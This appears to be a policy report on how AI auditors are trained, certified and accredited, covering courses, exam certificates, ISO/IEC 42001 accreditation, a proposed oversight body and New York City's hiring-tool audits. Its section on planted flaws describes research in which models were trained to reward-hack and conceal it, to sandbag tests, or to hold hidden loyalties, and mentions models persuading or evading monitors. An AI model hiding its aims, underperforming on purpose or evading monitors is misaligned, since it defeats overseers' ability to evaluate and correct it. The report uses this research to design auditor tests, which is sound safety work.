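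EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, gives staff practical experience with AI through a scheme called Client Zero. The firm tries out AI on its own systems before offering it to clients, and staff who don't normally develop AI help to build and govern it. Gareth James, an EY partner, told the conference reported by ICAEW that anyone who assures an AI system should have used such systems and helped to build one. EY staff can also earn internal credentials, from bronze to platinum, at their own pace.

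Training of this kind fits the job closely, and trainees can work on real systems from the first day. But an auditor who practises on an employer's own systems gets little experience with clients who withhold documents. An internal badge also means little to a regulator who cannot see what the holder did to earn it. And a firm that trains someone well may lose that person to a competitor. Smaller firms told the UK government that they struggle to attract and keep skilled staff, which gives them less reason to pay for training.

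A firm can use a client's data to teach its staff to check a hiring tool, but it can teach them to evaluate frontier models, as METR does, only if an AI company gives them access to its models. In practice, this limits in-house training in frontier evaluation to the AI companies, a few government institutes and a handful of nonprofits.

### How many people qualify each year

Nobody keeps a register of new evaluators, so any annual figure is an estimate. The one below counts people who, under an experienced supervisor, could set up an existing test on a frontier model, notice if the test was broken and explain the result. Few of them could lead an audit.

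The known inputs are the 40 places on the Valencia course, the 55 people the two ARENA courses produced between them, and the 120 fellows MATS planned for in the summer. The rest are assumptions: 100 fellows in each of the winter and autumn MATS cohorts, and two cohorts of 25 a year at each of LASR Labs and Pivotal. The share of people who can run an evaluation by the end is also assumed to be 50%, 75% or 100% for Valencia, 60%, 80% or 100% for ARENA, and 20%, 35% or 50% for the fellowships, where most people work on something else.

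| Route | Places in 2026 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valencia programme | 40 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| ARENA, two courses | 55 | 33 | 44 | 55 |
| MATS, three cohorts | 320 | 64 | 112 | 160 |
| LASR Labs and Pivotal | 100 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| All courses | 515 | 137 | 221 | 305 |
| All courses, counting each person once | | 113 | 182 | 251 |
| In-house training only (a guess) | | 25 | 50 | 150 |
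| **Total** | | **138** | **232** | **401** |

The correction for double counting comes from *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which traced 647 former fellows and found that 139 (21.5%) had done another fellowship. If each of those 139 people took exactly two courses, dividing the course totals by 1.215 removes the repeats.

The world therefore trains perhaps 230 people a year who can run a frontier evaluation, though the true figure could plausibly be from 140 to 400. The estimate depends most on the share of MATS fellows who learn to evaluate models. If that share is 20% rather than 35%, the central estimate falls by about 40. The estimate also leaves out smaller and remote fellowships. If 1,500 people a year finished one and a tenth of them could run an evaluation, they would add 150.

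Other considerations lower the figure. Some students could already do the work, since eight of the 26 on the summer ARENA course had previous experience in AI safety. Many graduates go to AI companies or into research unrelated to auditing. An international agency could hope to recruit only a fraction of each year's graduates, and would compete for them with METR, the AI companies and national institutes.

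The supply is also fragile because one funder, Coefficient Giving, supports the Valencia programme, ARENA and MATS, which together provide 415 of the 515 places. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, most of the training could disappear within a year.

### How quickly the content goes out of date

ARENA has to revise its materials regularly because, it says, a leading technique can become obsolete within months. The summer 2026 course added a chapter on alignment science and material on AI control, and its students asked for more on red teaming and on programming with AI agents.

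RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture that accompanies a textbook on training language models, describes several changes in how evaluators question models. Evaluators used to put several worked examples before each question, because a model might not otherwise do the task they intended. From 2022 developers trained models to follow instructions, and evaluators gradually dropped the examples. Evaluators started using other models as judges when models began to give long, open-ended answers that could not be marked against an answer key. Now they often put an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and check what it manages to do there. Someone who learned only how to write prompts in 2022 would know little about running such a test.

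Yet much of what an evaluator knows survives these changes. The material at Northeastern University advises anyone who uses a model as a judge to check a sample of its verdicts against human ones. Model judges may go out of fashion, but a careful evaluator will still check a new instrument against a trusted one. The same division runs through the rest of the work:

| Subject | What lasts | What goes out of date |
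|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Asking whether a test captures the ability it is named after | Particular benchmarks, once most models pass them |
| Experimental design | Baselines, controls, sample sizes | The software that runs the tests |
| Evidence | Tracing a claim to its source; looking for what is missing | Lists of known model behaviours |
| Interviewing | Open questions; checking answers against records | Who does what at a given company |
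| Ethics | Conflicts of interest; confidentiality; admitting doubt | The terms of current access agreements |

If two weeks of a five-week course cover fast-changing material, and half of that material goes out of date each year, each graduate would need about a week of retraining a year. A full-time inspector could manage that, but it would be harder for someone who audits occasionally and has another job.

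Today's courses are stronger on technical subjects than on non-technical ones. The Valencia programme covers measurement and experimental method well, and the ARENA students who asked about baselines and statistical significance wanted more teaching of this kind. But neither syllabus lists interviewing or examining company records, both of which METR has needed in its reviews. Financial auditors, investigators and journalists have taught these skills for decades, so a training body could borrow from them now without waiting for the science of evaluation to settle.

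### Academics as part-time auditors

One proposal for increasing the supply of auditors is to train academic researchers who would keep their university posts and audit AI companies for a few weeks a year. Many already know how to design an experiment and find the weak point in an argument, and they have specialist knowledge that a short course could not teach. The summer students at ARENA included twelve people with a doctorate or working towards one, in fields as distant from AI as epidemiology and particle physics. But many of them wanted to leave academia for AI safety, which makes them candidates for full-time jobs rather than part-time auditing.

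Academics already advise regulators on AI. The Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV) reports that José Hernández-Orallo, a central figure in the Valencia programme, has joined a committee of 60 experts that helps the European Commission's AI Office assess the risks of general-purpose models. But auditing takes much more time and access than advising, and doing it part-time looks unpromising. If 200 academics each gave 20 days a year, they would do the work of about 18 full-time auditors. Training them on the Valencia model would take 150 scheduled hours each, or 20 working days, which is all the time they would give in the first year. The scheme would be worthwhile only if most of them stayed for several years.

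Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem. Academics with a university salary don't depend on audit fees, but AI researchers often want other things from the companies, such as grants, computing power, access to unreleased models, co-authors, and jobs for their students. Such links are ordinary and often productive. Mason-Williams, for instance, presented research in Valencia that came from a collaboration with Microsoft Research, and the programme's speakers included staff of Microsoft Research and Google DeepMind. But an academic who hopes to work with a company has a reason to evaluate it leniently, and may do so without noticing.

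Disclosure and cooling-off periods, which Brundage and colleagues propose for audit firms, would help here too. Academics would have to declare company support for their students and laboratories as well as for themselves, and the agency, not the company, would have to choose who audits whom. But strict rules would shrink the pool. Suppose that each of four AI companies has ties to a quarter of the suitable academics, and that these ties are independent of one another. Three quarters of the academics could then audit any one company, but only about a third could take part in a comparison of all four.

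Secrecy causes trouble even for academics with no such ties. METR has to keep the team with inside access to Anthropic apart from its other researchers, but a professor would be both evaluator and researcher. A professor who had read about a company's unpublished method would go back to a laboratory working on similar problems, and could hardly ignore the method when planning the next experiment. The company would have good reason to object, and so would the professor's doctoral students, whose papers might have to wait for the company's permission.

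Academics would therefore be most useful on narrow questions that require little secret material. A virologist could judge how much a model's instructions would help someone with basic laboratory training, and a statistician could check whether a test included enough attempts to support its conclusion. Full-time auditors would keep their access to the company and remain responsible for the overall finding.

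## Exams and certificates for individual auditors

Employers who cannot watch an auditor at work have to rely on other evidence of competence. For people who evaluate frontier models, that evidence is probably published research, a fellowship such as MATS or a colleague's recommendation. In the wider market for AI audits, several organisations sell certificates, most of them less than three years old. The main ones test knowledge of governance and audit procedure. They could help an inspectorate fill some of its posts, but would be of little use in identifying people who can examine a frontier model.

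### The main certificates

ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate (AAIA) in May 2025. According to ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*, candidates must already hold the association's certificate for information systems auditors (CISA) or, if they work in IT audit or advice, one of several accounting and internal-audit qualifications. An engineer who builds capability tests at METR could not get the certificate without first qualifying as an auditor or accountant.

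The IAPP, an association best known for its privacy certificates, also offers an Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate (AIGP). Its *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024) sets no prerequisites and lists compliance staff, data scientists and social scientists among the likely candidates.

Other certificates are based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 for how organisations manage their AI. The certification bodies PECB (2026) and TRECCERT each offer one for lead auditors, who check whether an organisation has the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records that the standard requires.

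Price keeps few people out. IAPP's *AIGP Exam* lists a fee of $799 for non-members, and ISACA charged non-members $599 in 2025.

| | AAIA | AIGP | ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | ISACA | IAPP | Several, including PECB and TRECCERT |
| Start | May 2025 | 2024 | After December 2023 |
| Prerequisites | CISA, or an accounting or internal-audit qualification plus a role in IT audit or advice | None | Set by each issuer |
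| Exam | 90 multiple-choice questions in 150 minutes; pass mark 450 on a scale from 200 to 800 | 100 multiple-choice questions in 165 minutes | Set by each issuer; TRECCERT's is online |
| Subjects | Governance and risk; AI operations; audit techniques | Foundations; laws and standards; development; deployment | Auditing an AI management system against the standard |
| Cost | $459 for members, $599 for others, plus $50 to apply | $649 for members, $799 for others | €699 at TRECCERT (€519 introductory) |
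| Renewal | 30 hours of study over three years, at least 10 a year; annual fee of $20 or $35 | 20 credits every two years; $250 for non-members | Periodic recertification |

Two smaller schemes concentrate on the audit itself. BABL AI, an American company that audits algorithms, offers a certificate in AI and algorithm auditing through a series of courses, including one on the statistics of testing for bias. ForHumanity, a nonprofit whose volunteers write audit criteria for particular laws, certifies people to audit against those criteria. Both schemes are closer to an auditor's daily work than the AIGP, but they mainly cover bias, governance and legal compliance, not dangerous capabilities.

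Figures for the number of certificate holders are hard to find. The IAPP had sold 10,000 AIGP training courses by the time Casovan, Brown and Ibeji recorded *AI governance professionals*, a video discussion marking the milestone. Some buyers will never have taken the exam, and some candidates pass it without the course. Still, 10,000 is far more than the 230 or so people a year who learn to run a frontier evaluation, so an agency that counted certificates would badly overestimate how many inspectors it could hire.

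### What the ISACA exam covers

The AAIA deserves the closest look because it is for auditors and its issuer publishes a detailed outline. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, governance and risk make up 33% of the exam, AI operations 46%, and auditing tools and techniques 21%. The exam has 90 questions, so these shares are about 30, 41 and 19 questions.

The operations part has seven topics: data management, development methods, change management, supervision of the AI's outputs, testing techniques, threats, and incident response. Assuming these carry equal weight, about six of the 90 questions would cover ways of testing an AI system. On the same assumption, another four would cover audit testing and sampling. The rest of the exam is mostly about how an organisation runs its AI.

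ISACA also lists 23 tasks that a holder should be able to do. Twenty-one begin with "evaluate", but the word means reviewing an organisation's arrangements, not testing a model. Seven concern programmes for managing changes, configurations, data, access, privacy, vulnerabilities and incidents. The task closest to model testing is to evaluate algorithms and models so that they fit the organisation's business objectives, policies and procedures. No task mentions dangerous capabilities, safety cases, or models that behave differently when tested.

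At a bank that uses a model to score loan applications, an AAIA holder should know to ask who approved the model's last update, whether staff tested the update before release, who can change the model, and what the bank did after the last failure. An auditor should ask an AI company the same questions, but a company could answer them all well and still have a model that can help someone build a weapon.

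#### What multiple choice can and cannot test

Each AAIA question has four answer choices, one of which is best. The AIGP exam uses a similar format, with some case studies and some questions that have several correct answers. One sample question in the IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) is about the primary purpose of an AI impact assessment. The choices are the return on investment, the potential benefits and harms, the computing power needed, and the design of the system. Someone who had never seen an impact assessment could correctly pick the second. The exam itself surely has harder questions, but the IAPP recommends a minimum of only 30 hours of study, compared with about 340 for the Valencia programme.

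A well-written multiple-choice question can test some judgement. An examiner could describe a company's evidence and ask which of four gaps is the most serious. However, the candidate would be choosing from a list that already contained the gap, and most of what readers need from an auditor is the ability to notice gaps without one. METR's reviewers, for example, had no such list when they noticed that Anthropic's benchmark left out attempts to persuade the monitor.

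### Could a holder evaluate a frontier model?

Running a dangerous-capability evaluation requires the practical skills that ARENA teaches in its fourth week, from threat modelling to building an agent that attempts the tasks. The evaluator also has to read the records of what the model did and compare the model's score with a baseline, such as the performance of human experts or an earlier model.

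AAIA candidates study testing and sampling, but they can pass the exam without ever having tested a model. The same applies to the AIGP. An ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor learns to check whether a company has a procedure for assessing risk and follows it, but a company can follow its procedure and still assess the risk wrongly.

Certificate holders would be better prepared to judge parts of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Suppose a developer argues that a dangerous model is safe because only 40 vetted employees can use it. An experienced IT auditor would ask for the access records, look for former employees' accounts, and check whether administrators can bypass the limit. A machine-learning researcher might not think of any of these checks. But if the developer argues that the model is too weak to evade its monitors,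 the auditor has to decide whether the tests would have detected that ability if the model had it, and the certificates provide no evidence of that skill.

So the certificate alone would not prepare a holder to do either job. Some holders could do both from what they have learned elsewhere, and many would be useful members of a team. At AAL-2, where governance is part of the audit, a team without anyone trained in audit procedure would probably miss a lot. An inspectorate could accept the AAIA as evidence of audit training and test technical skill separately.

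The renewal rules also suit slower-moving fields. ISACA requires AAIA holders to study AI for at least ten hours a year (*How do I maintain my AAIA?*), and the IAPP requires about the same, at 20 credits over two years. An evaluator whose technical training goes out of date at the rate estimated for ARENA's course would need about a week of study a year, roughly four times as much. Holders whom ISACA selects for a check must produce evidence such as an attendance roster or a certificate of completion, which shows that they took part in some training but not that they can still do the work.

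### Who checks the certificates

In September 2025, the UK government found that certificates in AI assurance were of uncertain quality and that none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. That finding is now partly out of date. On August 18, 2026, UKAS extended PECB's existing accreditation for certifying people to cover its lead auditor and lead implementer certificates for ISO/IEC 42001. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) has accredited TRECCERT's versions of the same two certificates.

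Both accreditations use ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for organisations that certify people. The accreditor checks that the issuer bases its exam on an analysis of the job, keeps the exam secure and reliable, treats candidates impartially, and requires holders to renew their certificates. Employers can therefore be more confident that two people with the same certificate met the same requirement.

The accreditor does not decide whether ISO/IEC 42001 is the right standard to examine. Accreditation also does not show whether certificate holders audit better than other people, so the government's complaint that quality is hard to judge is still partly valid.

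The two best-known certificates, ISACA's AAIA and IAPP's AIGP, seem to have less outside checking than their issuers' older certificates. ISACA's 2025 guide for AAIA candidates lists four of the association's certificates, including CISA, as accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, but not the AAIA. IAPP's *Get Certified* lists four accredited privacy certificates, and the AIGP is not among them. Both exams were new at the time, and the issuers may seek accreditation later.

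techUK, a technology trade association, announced in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that it would lead the industry advisory group of the consortium working towards a British certificate. It will represent companies that build, buy and deploy AI. These companies know what auditors need to see, but some of them will also be audit clients, with an interest in undemanding auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an oversight body for AI auditors have substantial board membership from outside both the AI and auditing industries. The same rule would make sense for whoever writes the exam.

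### Tiers, endorsements and modular tracks

Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates. All auditors would first qualify in a foundational tier that covers AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then add endorsements in capability evaluation, alignment, control, information security, cybersecurity or biosecurity. The scheme would need ways to hold auditors to account. Its standards could rise over time, which matters in a young field because standards strict enough for 2030 might leave almost nobody qualified now.

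In their interview study, Groves and colleagues raise a related idea, modular tracks, which would let people qualify for different kinds of assurance work. An auditor of hiring tools could take only the track for that work, whereas a tiered scheme would require them to pass the common foundation first. Modular tracks suit the broad market, where jobs have little in common. For a team that examines one frontier company, a common foundation is worth the extra time because it makes abstraction errors less likely.

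Endorsements would also let an agency check from its records that a team covers every specialism before sending it out. Six people with two endorsements each could cover each of the six specialisms twice, so the team could lose any one member to illness or a conflict of interest without losing a specialism. If auditors held only a general certificate, the records would not show whether all six were cybersecurity experts.

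Brundage and colleagues would still let people without the certificate take part in limited roles, such as technical analysis. This is sensible while so few people are qualified. A virologist who advises on one test doesn't need a course in audit methods, and junior staff need somewhere to learn. But the team would have to say in its report who did what, because otherwise a firm could put one certified auditor's name on work done mostly by novices.

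Such a scheme would be difficult to launch because the few people who could write and mark the first exams in alignment or control are also needed to carry out audits. The subjects are also unsettled, as nobody yet knows how to rule out a hidden aim in a model. An endorsement in alignment could certify that the holder knows the current methods and their weaknesses, but not that the holder can establish whether a model is aligned.

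### Do certificates reward box-ticking?

Critics of certificates worry that auditors will learn to pass exams and fill in forms. Brundage and colleagues share part of this worry. They list the danger that frontier auditing becomes a "checkbox exercise" or falls behind the industry as one of the field's most urgent challenges. Certificates could also weaken oversight if regulators stop checking once a certified auditor has signed, or if companies choose the cheapest certified auditor over a better one who never took the exam.

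The criticism fits today's exams fairly well. Candidates can prepare for the AAIA with a bank of more than 200 practice questions, and a good memory helps a lot. Certificates can also predict performance poorly. MATS found that its fellows' scores on a standard coding test had almost no relation to how well they later did, even though the test looked relevant.

A short list of standard questions, learned by every auditor, would still prevent elementary mistakes. For example, an auditor who forgets to ask whether the company tested the same version of the model that it released can reach a worthless conclusion, even if the rest of the audit is excellent. Certificates also give issuers a way to discipline auditors. ISACA can investigate a holder who breaches its code of ethics and revoke the certificate, though it cannot stop that person from auditing.

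The objection is mainly about what an exam rewards, which examiners can change. Computer security faced the same complaint, and some of its certificates now require candidates to do the job. OffSec, a security training company, gives candidates for its OSCP certificate nearly 24 hours to break into computers on a private network, where memorised definitions are of little use, and then another day to write a report on how they did it. In an equivalent exam for AI auditors, candidates could examine a model with a real flaw.

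### Testing auditors on planted flaws

On a real audit, nobody can be certain what the auditor missed. Examiners can avoid this problem by planting a flaw in a model and asking candidates to investigate the model without telling them what is wrong with it. The examiners then compare each candidate's report with the known flaw.

Anthropic tried this with human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). To create the flaw, the researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about mistakes supposedly made by reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One such mistake was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these mistakes and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited other mistakes from the documents that it had never been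 rewarded for exploiting. It had apparently acquired a general aim of doing whatever it believed would score well.

Four teams had up to three days to work out what was wrong with the model, without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it. They had to notice the chocolate and find the aim that explained it. Three teams succeeded. Their methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in ways meant to draw out bad behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a model's internal activity into features a person can interpret. The fourth team, which could only question the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not find the aim.

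This experiment is good evidence that people with deep access can discover a model's hidden aim, but much weaker evidence about how to rank auditors. It tested four teams on one model, and the team that failed also had the least access, so it is unclear whether skill or access explains the failure. The aim may also have been easier to find than a natural one because the documents that created it were in the searchable training data. An aim that a model acquired by accident might not be traceable in this way.

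Auditors did worse in a later exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) by Taylor, Black and colleagues. It tested whether one team could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Another team trained five models, some of which hid part of their ability under certain conditions. The auditors could not reliably tell these from the ordinary models. Questioning a model from outside did not expose it when it convincingly imitated a weaker one. Training the sandbagging models on a single correct answer restored their full ability, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, which led to false alarms.

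Larger sets of flawed models now exist. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that direct questioning does not reveal. They used the set to test an automated auditing agent and its tools, not human candidates. An exam board could use the same method, but it would have to make new models and keep the answers secret, because candidates can study the published ones.

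#### How many models an exam would need

An exam with only a few models would often pass the wrong people. Suppose a strong auditor finds 80% of planted flaws, a weak one finds 50%, and each model is an independent test. The table shows how often each auditor would pass, and how long the exam would take at half a day per model or at three days per model, the limit in Anthropic's experiment.

| Flawed models | Flaws needed to pass | Strong auditor passes | Weak auditor passes | Time at half a day each | Time at three days each |
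|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 74% | 19% | 2.5 days | 15 days |
| 10 | 7 | 88% | 17% | 5 days | 30 days |
| 20 | 14 | 91% | 6% | 10 days | 60 days |

In an exam with five models, about a quarter of strong candidates fail and nearly a fifth of weak ones pass. An exam with twenty models is much fairer, but at three days per model it would take 60 days, which is longer than the whole ARENA course.

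The exam also needs sound models, because a candidate who declared every model flawed would find every flaw but be useless as an auditor. If half the models were sound, the examiners could count false alarms as well as flaws found, but the exam would take twice as long. They could also ask candidates how confident they were in each finding, then check whether findings rated 90% certain were right about 90% of the time. METR's reviewers had to make this kind of judgement when they agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted its methods.

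A training school could spread the cost by using the models as coursework. Trainees who examined two models a week for ten weeks would finish with a record of twenty, and would learn from each one. The school could set half-day problems for individuals and a few longer ones for teams, since inspectors would work in teams.

#### Flaws in documents and records

The same method could test the skills that ISACA's exam covers only through multiple-choice questions. Examiners could write a safety case with one faulty step, such as a benchmark that omits an obvious way to evade a monitor, and ask candidates to find it and explain which conclusions it undermines. They could also remove one training run from an otherwise consistent set of company records, or have an actor play an engineer who gives accurate but incomplete answers. Such documents would cost far less to prepare than specially trained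 models, so a training body could begin with them.

Candidates know that an exam probably contains a flaw, so they search harder than they might after many routine audits of a friendly company. Their exam scores therefore show what they can do at their best. To measure ordinary work, an oversight body could have a second auditor with equivalent access repeat an audit, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. If the two disagree, at least one has made a mistake, but both may miss the same flaw, so an inspectorate would need planted flaws as well as repeat audits.

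## Accrediting audit firms, and what happened where audits were required first

A practical exam can show whether one auditor is competent, but companies buy audits from firms. They also need to know that the firm sends competent people, gives them enough time and doesn't soften their findings for a paying client. In many industries, an accreditation body checks this. The first working example in AI is certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how organisations manage their AI.

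### The chain behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a diagnostic system, and the supplier shows it an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The hospital has never met the auditors who examined the supplier. It trusts them because of a chain of organisations and rules:

| Link | Example | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | Sets the criteria |
| Accreditation body | UKAS | Checks that the audit firm is competent and impartial |
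| Accredited firm | BSI | Chooses the auditors and issues the certificate |
| Auditors | A team from BSI | Compare the supplier's policies and records with the standard |
| Audited company | The supplier | Runs the management system and provides the evidence |

UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* explains that two further standards govern the audit firm. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to any firm that certifies management systems, whether for quality, safety or AI. It requires auditors to review the company's documents first and then check that staff follow them. A certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. The firm may not advise a client on building the system it will certify.

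ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for firms that audit AI management systems, including what their auditors must be competent to do. According to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), the work takes technical knowledge of AI, auditing skill, ethics, law and familiarity with the client's industry, a mix that one person rarely has. A firm therefore needs a team that covers them all. A lead auditor's personal certificate is useful evidence about one member of that team, but the firm must still judge whether the whole team can do the job.

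UKAS assessors read the firm's procedures and watch its auditors at work on a real client, which UKAS calls a witnessed assessment. In September 2025 UKAS was doing this in Britain, the United States, China and India. Witnessing is the part of the chain most like a practical exam, although a firm that knows UKAS is coming has a strong incentive to send its best auditors.

Accreditation bodies assess one another under international agreements so that a certificate issued in one country is recognized in others. They also need to hold audit firms to the same requirements. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, NABCB, now includes the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006.

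Some organisations have more than one role in the chain. BSI, Britain's national standards body, published the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006, and a BSI company also sells certification. Such overlap is common in older industries, but it makes the accreditor's check on impartiality more important.

#### Nearly two years to the first accreditation

ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023. By September 2025, seven firms were close to finishing UKAS's pilot and another twelve were working on their applications. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported the first UKAS accreditation, BSI's, in November 2025, 23 months after the standard came out. BSI also holds accreditations from the Dutch and American accreditation bodies. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's UKAS accreditation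 in March 2026, and LRQA has since announced its own.

These firms had certified other management systems for years, so UKAS mainly had to check their new competence in AI. Frontier evaluation has no settled standard and few established firms, so a similar scheme for accrediting evaluators would probably take longer than two years.

#### What the certificate leaves out

Audits in this chain cover management systems, not the behaviour of models. Auditors would check that the hospital's supplier has a procedure for testing its product on different groups of patients, that someone is responsible for the tests, and that there are records of them. They would not run the product on scans themselves, and the hospital would not learn from the certificate how many tumours the product misses. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of technology policy, warned that people sometimes wrongly assume ISO/IEC 42006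 covers every kind of AI audit.

A different standard, ISO/IEC 17025, covers testing laboratories and would suit an organisation like METR better. But an accredited laboratory has to show that its methods are valid for their purpose and evaluate the uncertainty in its results. Few tests of dangerous capabilities could meet those conditions today. An accreditor can check a food laboratory's salt measurements by sending it a sample with a known amount of salt. Accreditors could eventually check AI evaluators in the same way, using models with planted flaws.

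### AEF-1 and the terms of an evaluation

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, has started with a simpler step than accreditation, a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. It covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access and constraints on publication. Brundage and colleagues describe the forum's work as a baseline for contracts between evaluators and AI companies, and they want independent watchdogs to check whether published assessments meet the standard.

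These demands go beyond the current practice of some AI companies, which Brundage and colleagues note don't disclose even who evaluated their models. METR disclosed terms of this kind in its October review of Anthropic's report. Without such disclosure, a reader couldn't tell whether the evaluator investigated freely or the company chose the questions.

A company and an evaluator can adopt AEF-1 in their next contract, without waiting for a new law or institution. But meeting the standard doesn't show that the evaluator is competent, since a novice could disclose every restriction on the work and still run a worthless test.

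Governments have also begun to write guidance. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links government AI bodies in ten jurisdictions, published best practices for third-party evaluators. The network includes Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, so its guidance could become a common starting point for an international agency. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' association, supports outside assessment only "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when it is appropriate.

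### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a stronger check than voluntary terms. They propose a body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The AI version would be a nonprofit that sets standards for frontier auditors, inspects their work, and grants and revokes their credentials. It could fine auditors for serious violations or refer them to the authorities. Governments would give final approval to its standards to give them public authority.

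A private body could pay more than a government department, which would help it compete for staff who could earn far more at the companies whose audits they inspect. It could also change its standards faster. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it set lasting goals but let the methods for meeting them change, because a rule that names a particular test could be obsolete before the next audit.

#### Who would pay for it

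The PCAOB gets most of its money from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. A company cannot reduce its fee by complaining about a strict inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose several sources of money for the AI body but do not settle on a formula. A levy on AI companies would be steadier than donations, if the companies had no say in how the body spent it.

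The audits also need funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, would help to start. Pooling the money would make each auditor less dependent on a single client. But if the Forum chose the auditors, one who offended the whole industry would still risk losing work, so someone else would need to appoint them.

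#### Keeping the body independent

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry or government it should be watching. Brundage and colleagues would make capture by one government harder by letting several governments appoint and remove board members, and by seeking endorsement of the standards in more than one country. They would limit the industry's influence with both outside board members and open rules on conflicts of interest.

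A board that answers to several governments may deadlock when one of them wants to protect a national champion, and a standard that every government can accept may be weak. Brundage and colleagues would allow some requirements to vary by jurisdiction, which avoids deadlock but makes audits harder to compare.

The PCAOB's record is a reason both to want such a body and not to expect too much from it. In its 2023 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered adequate evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits it reviewed. It picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But accounting already had a common curriculum, licences and a century of practice by then, so inspectors of AI audits should expect to find at least as many faults.

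#### Liability

Auditors also need some protection from lawsuits. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could sue a small evaluator for publishing a critical finding, and Brundage and colleagues fear that this risk would lead auditors to turn down the riskiest systems. They recommend a safe harbour, which would legally protect auditors who work in good faith and follow established practice. It would have to be narrow, because full immunity would remove one of the main reasons for a careless auditor to improve.

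### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City required audits before it had an oversight body, a professional standard or many auditors. Under its Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates or decide on promotions must obtain an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law took effect on January 1, 2023, and enforcement began on July 5.

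The audit is a small calculation. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, race and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

#### How many employers complied

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

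Nobody knows how many of the others broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two companies could use the same software, and only the one that gave the software's score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. The study introduced the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer broke the law, decided that it doesn't apply, or uses no such tool.

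Employers also had a financial reason not to publish their ratios. The study put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 might help a rejected candidate bring a much larger discrimination claim.

#### Who did the audits

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits published in 44 reports by November 2024. Eleven auditors produced the reports, and three firms (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half of them.

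City rules required auditors to be independent but did not require them to pass an exam or hold a licence. The practitioners the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed came from social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. With no recognised standard for algorithm audits, one firm borrowed from a general assurance standard for accountants and another group's draft criteria.

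They also disagreed about what the job was. Some only calculated the ratios and wrote the report. Others prepared a client's data before the audit, advised on how to reduce bias afterwards, or certified that someone else had done the audit properly. Some refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor shouldn't advise a client. Many worked for companies they already knew. For a few early audits, the employer used another of its own departments, which it considered independent enough.

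One interviewee compared the law to a first pancake, which usually turns out badly but has to come before the better ones. The institute itself concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of outside audits.

#### What was wrong with them

Many audits had faults that a common method should have prevented or a competent reviewer should have caught. Some auditors used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when there are too few real records. One of these audits used candidate scores generated by a random-number function. Another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Neither audit could show much about how the tool treated real people.

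The basic ratio was also hard to interpret in many audits. The law compares each group with the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

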